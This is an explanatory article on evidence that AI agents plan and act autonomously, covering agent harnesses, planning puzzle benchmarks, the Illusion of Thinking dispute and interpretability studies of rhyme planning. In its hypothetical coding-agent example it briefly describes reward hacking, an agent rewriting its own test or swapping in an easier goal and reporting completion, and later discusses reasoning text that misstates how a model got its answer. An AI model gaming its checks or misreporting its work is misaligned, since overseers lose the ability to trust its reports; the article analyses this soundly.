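# Planning and problem-solving by AI agents as evidence of autonomous capability

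## What counts as planning, autonomy and evidence for them

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a computer, receive the result and act again. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Tools let it search the web, edit files, run code and send messages. Agents now finish work that takes skilled people hours or days, and along the way they write plans, recover from errors and change course. This behaviour raises two separate questions: whether it amounts to planning, and whether it means that an agent could complete a complex task without people. The answers depend on terms that researchers use in several ways.

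### The agent loop

A run begins with a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program. Software around the model combines the goal with standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and passes the text to the model. The model's output may include a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model writes before it answers or acts. It may also include a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a page or change a file. The model cannot carry out the call itself, so the software does, then adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The model's next output can then depend on the result. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time, money or number of rounds.

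Most writers call the surrounding software the harness, and some call it the scaffold. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) say that ReAct, a 2023 method that alternated a model's reasoning with its actions, formalized the cycle. They argue that a language model without a harness is not an agent, because it has no tools and no memory that lasts from one call to the next. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a chatbot's ordinary single answer as the limiting case, with one model call and no action.

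*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks the length of the accumulated text each round and, past a certain threshold, condenses it before the model runs again. A plan that the model wrote early on can then guide later actions only if the condensed text still contains it.

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, using the example of an agent that does research through a web browser. The components determine how the agent breaks up its task and when it stops, which notes it keeps, which tools it has, and which standing instructions it follows, such as preferring primary sources. They also confine the agent to certain sites and one folder, require the user's approval before it signs in anywhere or uploads a file, check that the cited pages support its claims, and retry failed page requests. Someone who read only the log might attribute a retry to the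 model's persistence, when ordinary code produced it.

The same caution applies to the order of the steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, separates workflows, in which a programmer's code fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. A workflow can run through many stages over several hours without the model planning any of them.

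A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results. In a later guide to testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent that books flights may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A trajectory is one kind of behavioural trace, which is anything observable that a system leaves behind and that people read as a sign of an ability. Scores, usage records and incident logs also count.

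How impressive the traces look depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or further training. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve. A low score after little elicitation does not give such a bound, because a better prompt or another tool might have raised it.

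### Planning, reacting and routine

Planning is choosing what to do now by working out what it will lead to several steps later. The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso), which predates today's agents, describes it as choosing and organizing actions that can achieve an objective. Nau's lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025) reduce the method to prediction plus search. The planner predicts the state each possible action would produce and searches through the possible arrangements of actions. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) sets three conditions for deliberate choice: the system must represent its goal explicitly, generate courses of action by predicting their effects, and apply some criterion to pick the best. A mobile robot that compares routes on a map and takes the quickest meets all three.

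A system that only reacts chooses its next action directly from the present situation. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a bird that moves its eyes, head and body to keep a target in view, which is purposeful but requires no thought about later steps. Another bird drops stones into a pitcher until the rising water brings a floating worm within reach. To do this, it has to connect a series of actions that bring a reward only at the end.

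Learned routines are harder to distinguish from planning, because a routine can be long and can include steps that make sense only in light of later ones. A cook who has made the same stew two hundred times soaks the beans the night before without thinking about it. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the difference in computational terms. A habitual system stores the average reward that each action has brought, as if in a look-up table. Using these stored values takes little computation, but they do not adjust to a change until the system has experienced the consequences. A planning system has a causal model of its environment, which requires far more computation but lets the system change its behaviour quickly once the model changes. Planned behaviour can also become routine, since, as Ghallab and colleagues point out, an actor can learn to turn complex deliberation into low-level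 commands.

Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) note in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* that habits and other strategies often generate behaviour consistent with planning. To tell them apart, experimenters typically change something and watch how the animal responds. They may block a familiar path to see whether it finds a detour, or make a food unattractive by pairing it with illness and then check whether the animal still presses the lever that used to deliver it. An animal that predicts the outcome should press less, while one that acts from habit should keep pressing.

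In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) use "planning" to mean that a model selects a future token (a word or piece of a word) in advance and generates the tokens in between so that they lead to it. They contrast this with improvising one token at a time. Planning across a line of text is on a much smaller scale than planning across a day of tool calls, and evidence of one does not establish the other.

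Plans also differ in when the thinking happens. An agent can plan every step before it acts where people have arranged the surroundings so that actions have predictable effects. Elsewhere the plan has to stay partial. Ghallab and colleagues describe a hotel guest who leaves breakfast for his room, notices that the lift is on another floor, takes the stairs, realizes after a few steps that his key is still on the table and goes back for it. The trip is too simple to need a plan, but he deliberates throughout. Ghallab and colleagues expect an actor to finish deliberating before it acts only in exceptional circumstances, partly because making small mistakes and trying again often takes less effort than thorough forethought.

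How an agent responds to a surprise is better evidence of planning than how tidy its trajectory is. An agent that is planning should change its later steps to fit the new fact while keeping the same goal. Failed commands and second attempts are not in themselves evidence against planning.

### Three senses of autonomy

*Autonomous capability* is the ability to finish a task without human help. *Permitted autonomy* is the freedom to run unsupervised, which people grant or withhold. *Autonomy over goals* means setting one's own goals or keeping to a goal over time. People arguing about agents often switch from one of these meanings to another.

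*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grades what an agent can do on one five-level scale and what an organization authorizes it to do on another. It compares this with employment, where a person fully able to do a job may still need someone's approval before doing it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses autonomy to mean something close to permission, namely the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. On this definition, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it is designed to run without its user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model's behaviour,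 the user's supervision and the product's design. An unsupervised six-hour run therefore shows that someone allowed the agent to work alone for that long, but doesn't show how well it performed.

Autonomy over goals can mean setting intermediate goals, choosing final goals or keeping to a goal over time. Any planner sets intermediate goals, and an agent does so trivially when it decides to read a file before editing it. Even the highest level of permission in Zheng and colleagues' scheme does not let agents choose final goals, because people still write the policies within which the agents decide, though they no longer set each goal. Keeping to a goal is closer to ordinary competence. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls it coherence, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan instead of drifting or contradicting earlier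 commitments. An agent needs coherence to complete a long task, but it can do so without choosing its own final goals.

Most of the available evidence is about autonomous capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Feng and colleagues would prefer that testers measure autonomy and capability separately.

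Capability does not imply planning, either. Vending machines and driverless trains work without an operator, but Ghallab and colleagues point out that their designers have done the deliberating. The machines handle the variations their designers foresaw, and a person takes over when something else happens. An agent trained on thousands of similar tasks might be in a similar position. According to Ghallab and colleagues, the need for deliberation grows with the diversity of tasks and surroundings. Evidence of planning therefore matters when we use the tasks an agent has finished to predict how it will do on tasks unlike them.

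### One log and two readings

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a coding agent to add Excel export to a small sales program and to stop when all the tests pass. The harness lets the agent read and write files and run commands, but blocks internet access.

| What the log contains | The reading that credits planning | The reading that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a task list: read the code, write the export function, add a test, run all the tests. | The agent has worked out what the change requires and put the steps in a workable order. | The same list would suit almost any request for a new feature, and the standing instructions may demand one. |
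| It opens the sales report code and the existing tests before it changes anything. | It is gathering facts that later steps will need. | Reading before editing is a habit that programmers' records display everywhere. |
| It writes the function and a test, then runs the tests. They fail because a library for Excel files is missing. | It chose the test run ahead of time as a check on its work. | Running tests after an edit is routine. An agent that looked ahead might have checked for the library first. |
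| It tries to install the library, and the harness blocks the download. | It picked an action whose predicted effect would remove the obstacle. | The error message contained the library's name, and an install command is the usual sequel. |
| It writes that spreadsheet programs also open plain comma-separated files, revises its list, and rewrites the function and the test to match. | It compared alternatives by their effects and changed the plan to serve the same goal. | The substitute is a familiar one. The stated reason may accompany the choice without having produced it. |
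| All the tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished. | It compared the result with the goal and stopped once the two agreed. | It wrote the new test itself, and the user still has no Excel file. |

Reading this log more closely will not help a reader decide between the last two columns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a loop of reasoning, acting and observing does not establish that the written reasoning faithfully explains the computation behind an action. This caution applies even to the remark about comma-separated files, which looks like the best evidence of thought.

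Comparing runs gives better evidence. A tester could record in the project's notes that the Excel library is missing, and see whether the agent allows for this before it writes the function. Halfway through another run, the tester could tell the agent that the export is no longer needed, only correct totals, and see what the agent does with the remaining items on its list. If twenty unrelated requests all produce the same four-item list, the list is poor evidence that the agent thought ahead about any of them.

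The log is just as ambiguous about autonomy. The agent finished without help if a comma-separated file counts as completing the task. The blocked download reflects the agent's permissions and is not evidence about its skill. The user supplied the only goal, and the change of format either served that goal or quietly replaced it with an easier one. If the agent had rewritten the test just to get a pass, that would have been reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's scorer without doing what the task was meant to require.

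### Kinds of evidence

Planning puzzles, in which a program can check every move, are the best test of whether a system can produce a valid sequence of actions at all. They don't show how the system arrived at the sequence. Reasoning text and measurements of a model's internal activity give some evidence of that, particularly of whether the model had settled on a later step before reaching it. Timed tasks measure how large a job an agent can finish. Results are usually reported as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Simulated environments are better for testing whether performance holds up when each decision depends on many earlier ones.

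Unsolved problems can help show whether a system can find a method nobody has given it, since there is no published solution for it to repeat. Expert grading can establish whether a professional would accept the finished work, which automatic tests often don't measure. Records of everyday use show how much people leave to agents in practice, which depends on the people as much as on the agents. Anthropic contrasts these records with capability tests, which measure what a model can do in an idealized setting with no human interaction or real consequences, whereas in actual use the model pauses for feedback and people interrupt it. Case reports of large projects and unauthorized actions can show that an agent has done something at least once, but they are a poor guide to reliability, which is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task.

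## Planning puzzles with checkable answers

A classical planning problem is a puzzle that specifies which facts can be true, which actions change them and which facts must be true at the end. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses two files. The domain file describes the kinds of objects and the available actions, and the task file names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives a delivery example in which the domain file defines driving a truck between connected cities, and the task file puts a truck in Paris with a package for London.

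### How a program checks a plan

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must already be true, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, write the state t that follows from taking action a in state s as:

t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action changes the current state by removing the facts it makes false and adding the facts it makes true. All other facts stay the same. A sequence of actions is a plan if each action's preconditions hold just before it is applied and the final state contains every goal fact.

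The program VAL checks plans by these rules. It doesn't need a reference solution, and it accepts any valid plan, however roundabout. Checking takes one pass through the plan's steps, but finding a plan can take far longer because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every added step.

Blocksworld is the field's most familiar example. A hand moves blocks one at a time, using four actions. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

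| Action | Must already be true | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty |
| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear |
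| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty |

Suppose the yellow block sits on the red one, and the red and blue blocks are on the table. The goal is to have red on blue and blue on yellow. A solver that started with the first half of the goal would move yellow aside and put red on blue. It would then have to take red off again, because it can't pick up blue with red on top. The shortest plan moves yellow to the table, puts blue on yellow, and then puts red on blue.

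| Step | Preconditions the checker confirms | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from red | yellow is on red and clear, hand empty | hand holds yellow; red and blue on the table, both clear |
| 2. Put down yellow | hand holds yellow | all three on the table and clear, hand empty |
| 3. Pick up blue | blue is on the table and clear, hand empty | hand holds blue; red and yellow on the table, both clear |
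| 4. Stack blue on yellow | hand holds blue, yellow is clear | blue on yellow; yellow and red on the table; blue and red clear, hand empty |
| 5. Pick up red | red is on the table and clear, hand empty | hand holds red; blue on yellow, yellow on the table, blue clear |
| 6. Stack red on blue | hand holds red, blue is clear | red on blue, blue on yellow, yellow on the table; red clear, hand empty |

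The final state contains both goal facts, so the checker accepts the plan. No plan is shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Here is the same problem in invented words. The objects are J, K and M.

- *Grolt x* needs x fep, x lus and vond. It starts x tarn and ends x fep, x lus and vond.
- *Snib x* needs x tarn. It starts x fep, x lus and vond, and ends x tarn.
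- *Brask x y* needs x tarn and y lus. It starts x drims y, x lus and vond, and ends x tarn and y lus.
- *Plim x y* needs x drims y, x lus and vond. It starts x tarn and y lus, and ends x drims y, x lus and vond.

At the start, M drims J, J and K are fep, M and K are lus, and vond holds. The goal is that J drims K and K drims M. The solution is plim M J, snib M, grolt K, brask K M, grolt J, brask J K, which matches the earlier plan word for word.

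Most people would find this version much harder, although its states, legal moves and solutions are identical. Anyone who has played with blocks knows to clear the top of a pile first, and a language model's training text probably includes Blocksworld problems with solutions. The invented words remove both kinds of help. Conventional planning programs perform the same on either version because they don't use the words' meanings. If a model's score falls when only the words change, some of its original success depended on the wording.

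A model may recognize a puzzle's structure even when the wording is disguised, so a high score could still depend partly on memory. A low score doesn't prove that the earlier success was pure recall, since familiar words also make it easier to keep track of a long chain of facts.

### The claim that language models only retrieve

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built the *PlanBench* benchmark from such puzzles because the common-sense tasks then in use could not separate planning from retrieval. A model that produces a sensible plan for a dinner party may be adapting one of many it has read. PlanBench launched with Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics, along with versions of each disguised by misleading words or random strings. Two of its eight kinds of test require a plan, and the others cover related abilities, such as predicting what a plan will do or revising one after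 an unexpected change.

GPT-4 fell well short on many of these tests, including plan generation. In one task it solved, the goal was a stack of four blocks, with blue at the bottom, then red, orange and yellow. Four actions were enough, but GPT-4 used six because it unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one and put it back. The checker correctly accepted the plan.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of PlanBench, became the best-known sceptic. He led the 2024 position paper *LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks*, in which "modulo" means pairing the model with programs that verify its output. According to Corrêa and colleagues, sceptics in those years argued that language models match patterns and write fluently but cannot do the multistep problem solving that planning requires.

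The first reasoning models, which developers trained to write long chains of thought, brought only partial improvement. Kokel and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, on the component skills of planning, such as judging whether an action is possible in a given state or whether a sequence reaches the goal. On multiple-choice questions it averaged 87.31%, against 78.40% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without that training. On yes-or-no questions about the same skills, the researchers found no notable progress. On its weakest skill o1-preview scored only 63.08%, which is too low to support long plans well.

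### Results from 2025 and 2026

Corrêa and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison and have since revised their paper to include 2026 models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run past 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

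| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner, 2023 winner) | 234 | 234 |

These results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan, at least if planning means producing valid plans for unseen problems. The lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small given that each model had only one try, and relative performance varied widely by domain. In Spanner, where a worker collects tools and tightens nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best where the same pattern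 of actions repeats.

Gemini's reasoning text is a reason to take that seriously. In Blocksworld, the model often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal towers from scratch. This method solves any Blocksworld problem and produces the six-step plan above, but it requires hardly any comparison of alternatives. A model can therefore produce a very long valid plan by following a short routine.

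The reasoning text also showed that Gemini regularly recognized the disguised versions of Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Floortile and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. Going by the published counts, disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by a net seven in each group. If recognition explained its success, the loss should have been far larger in the domains it didn't recognize. Memory of particular domains is thus an unlikely explanation for most of the score, although this doesn't rule out the use of general routines learned from similar puzzles.

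PlanBench is now easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without outside help, scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on four PlanBench sets, including 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of Blocksworld. The paper mainly studies a different setup, in which the language model translates a written problem into PDDL and a conventional planner solves it. A validation program reports errors, and the model gets up to four rounds to produce and refine the translation.

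| PlanBench set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% |
| Obfuscated Deceptive Logistics | 7.3% | 100% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent with a planner installed. It is weak evidence of the model's own planning ability, because the conventional program did the search. The model's part was to state the problem correctly, which is a useful skill but one that can fail. On hard Sokoban problems, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 78% alone and 20% with the planner.

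The scores in the left-hand column may also be unreliable. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on its own on these sets, while GPT-5.4's four scores average about 28%. Because the smaller model scored higher, the gap may reflect settings or grading more than ability. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers by comparing each with a reference plan, so it might reject a valid alternative that VAL would accept. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the PlanBench scores varied by as much as ten points.

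None of these comparisons fully separates a problem's inherent difficulty from its wording. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi try to do this in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026) by changing the wording while holding the problem fixed. In 40 Blocksworld problems, they replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names for facts and actions with meaningless tokens. This left the length of each problem's shortest plan, their measure of structural difficulty, unchanged. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, solved 27 problems (67.5%) with ordinary names and 16 (40.0%) with all of them replaced. It attempted every problem, and the extra failures came from badly formed or impossible actions.

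This is clean evidence that wording by itself affects performance, but it comes from one older model on a small set of problems. The 95% confidence intervals at the two ends, 52.0–79.9% and 26.3–55.4%, overlap slightly. On separately generated problems, the same model did no worse when the wording was disguised, solving 35.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and 30.0% of ordinary Blocksworld problems. Debnath and colleagues tested no frontier models and make no claim about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of about 6% under full disguise suggests that the effect has shrunk in the strongest systems but not disappeared.

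### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a major argument about puzzles. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could increase in small steps. The puzzles were Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping (swapping two colours of checkers along a line), River Crossing and a version of Blocksworld. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium sizes, but past a certain size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning text, though they had not reached their length limit.

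In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player first shifts the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then shifts the smaller ones back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then:

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

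This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or M(n) = 2^n − 1. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

Critics led by Lawsen replied that the models ran out of output space before the growing number of moves could test their reasoning. The models had at most about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, a 12-disk answer would take about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk answer about 82,000, so the objection is clearly right for the largest puzzles. The prompt also told the models to write out complete move lists while still thinking, which uses up the space sooner.

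Token limits do not explain failures at eight disks, where the answer would take about 2,550 tokens, assuming 10 per move. Shojaee and colleagues dropped sizes above 12 disks from their revised paper and pointed out that models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of the 255. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help much. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a rerun with a 30,000-token budget in which no answer was cut off, and concludes that token limits were not the main factor.

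Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation more directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each request starting from where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

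River Crossing fared worse. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the original experiment included larger groups and counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now report only cases with fewer than six pairs, and argue that their conclusion stands because their models had already collapsed at three pairs, which need just 11 crossings. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs in the replication, so not all reasoning models of the time failed at that size.

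When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This case needs little planning, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, in 99 trips across and 98 back. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder for the model, because few sequences of crossings work. The number of steps in a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much planning it took.

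The finding that survives is narrower than the original title suggests. Several reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred exact moves, even when the method was well known and the answer fitted within their limits. This was a failure of execution at least as much as of planning. Later results count against the stronger suggestion of a fundamental barrier. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini, without a planner, solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems, and Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models produced valid plans of several hundred steps, though on other puzzles.

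### When reaching the goal isn't enough

The results from 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence that the best models can solve unseen problems with explicit rules, and that they do so more often than they could by recalling particular memorized answers. It is less clear how they do it. Kokel and colleagues caution that an agent that reaches a goal does not necessarily know how to plan, so they test the component skills separately. The Blocksworld recipe and the ferrying pair are good examples of this problem.

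Most work that people give to agents also lacks the conditions that make these puzzles checkable. Even a slightly unclear goal can make the scoring unreliable. In one trip-planning test that La Malfa and colleagues examined, the reference answers counted a travel day toward the stay in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini lost marks because they counted it only toward the stay in the departure city, which was also a reasonable reading.

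A PDDL problem includes the rules, so the solver never has to discover what an action does. Interactive games such as ARC-AGI-3 test that ability by withholding the rules. Nothing in a PDDL problem changes between writing a plan and carrying it out, either. PlanBench has a replanning test, but the prompt includes what has changed. The coding agent that needed an Excel library had no list of preconditions, and it had to try a download to find out that downloads were blocked.

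## Signs of planning in reasoning text and inside the model

To tell planning from a fixed routine, researchers look for signs that a model chose later steps before reaching them. They can read the chain of thought, where the model may write out a plan, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token.

A plan found in the reasoning text or inside the model may have no effect on what the model does. The best way to check is to change or remove the apparent plan, leave everything else alone and see whether the later behaviour changes to match. The animal experiments with food and levers follow the same logic.

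### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a useful test of planning because the second line has to make sense and also end on a particular sound. A model could choose the rhyme first and write toward it, or improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined which method Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used, expecting to find improvisation.

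Researchers gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out what led to "rabbit", they built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced part of its original components. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one recognizable concept, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit".

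The trace led back to the line break, where features for rhyming with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line to the "rabbit" features, which were promoting phrases of comparison, so the planned ending seemed to shape the words leading up to it.

Because this trace came from an approximate copy, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the wording before the rhyme as well. Suppressing both candidates and strengthening "green" made the model more likely to end the line on "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. This change had an effect only at the line break.

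Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may have improvised or the method may have missed the features. They also report that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish. The study is strong evidence that one model sometimes planned a rhyme, but it gives only weak evidence of how often models do so.

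### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because it is a closed model. They used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For example, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines rhyming with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick". They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single token in a new poem.

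Most of the models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally used the correct one. The words leading up to the rhyme often changed as well. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B would have ended its line "where true joy will sing", but after the intervention it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also checked whether the earlier words helped bring about the rhyme. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new one. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than by chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, though weaker in small ones.

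*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular later word and also shapes the preceding words so that the later word fits. Predicting a later word from the activations is not enough, because a model listing even numbers has predictable later outputs without needing to plan them.

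Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3 14B usually chose correctly, while the models with fewer than two billion parameters always chose "a". Suppressing features for the planned noun made correct uses of "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying the same features by five made "an" much more likely. The plan extends only one word past the article, but it meets both conditions.

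Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the new wording led to the new rhyme no better than the original wording did. In the traces, the models usually started the second line with little planning and retrieved the sound they had to match only near its end, which may explain this.

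Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how easily a researcher could mistake stored information for a plan. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. It did well at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme.

In Gemma 3 27B, the replacement switched up to 63% of endings to the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48–78%, from only five pairs of prompts). It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line, even though the rhyme was readable at the line break.

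The claim that planning is universal looks too strong. Maar and colleagues could redirect every model they tested by intervening on the last word of the first line, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Intervening on the last word may only alter the model's record of which sound to match, rather than replace an ending it had already chosen. Their test with the missing last word is stronger evidence, but any line that leads to its rhyme more often than chance passes it. Many models seem to prepare for a rhyme to some degree, but there is evidence for far fewer that they choose a particular ending and write toward it.

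### Eight tokens ahead

Gurnee and colleagues later found a similar effect in a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, July 2026). Their method lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to produce, immediately or later. The model completed a couplet about a soldier with a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" was on the list before the model began that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

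Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 prompts that depend on an unstated fact. For example, giving the number of legs on the animal that spins webs requires identifying the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across the 50 prompts, such replacements produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that the model takes an unspoken intermediate step when recalling a fact, but it doesn't show planning.

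Another of their experiments comes closer to testing how the model chooses an action. The model saw a series of earlier choices between A and B and was told whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in its activations before it answered, and swapping them there reversed the choice. The model was still choosing only its next action.

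The planning distances in all these experiments are tiny compared with the length of an agent's task. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, their probes did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequencies. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in Qwen3 14B. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, report that how far ahead models plan depends on the task and that predictions draw most on recent computations.

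By comparison, the written solution to an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi is more than 300 times as long as the distance to the rhyme. An agent that works for hours may write far more than that over many calls to the model. None of these experiments traces a plan that long through a model's activations. If an agent keeps a plan over hours, the plan is most likely to be found in the text that the harness passes from one call to the next.

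### Whether the reasoning text states what drove the answer

Written reasoning can contribute to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active of the word-like patterns their method identifies in Sonnet 4.5 while the model solved school-level maths problems. Its scores fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down intermediate results that it would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

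But a model's account of its own method can sound sensible and still be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The model gave this explanation after answering, not in a chain of thought.

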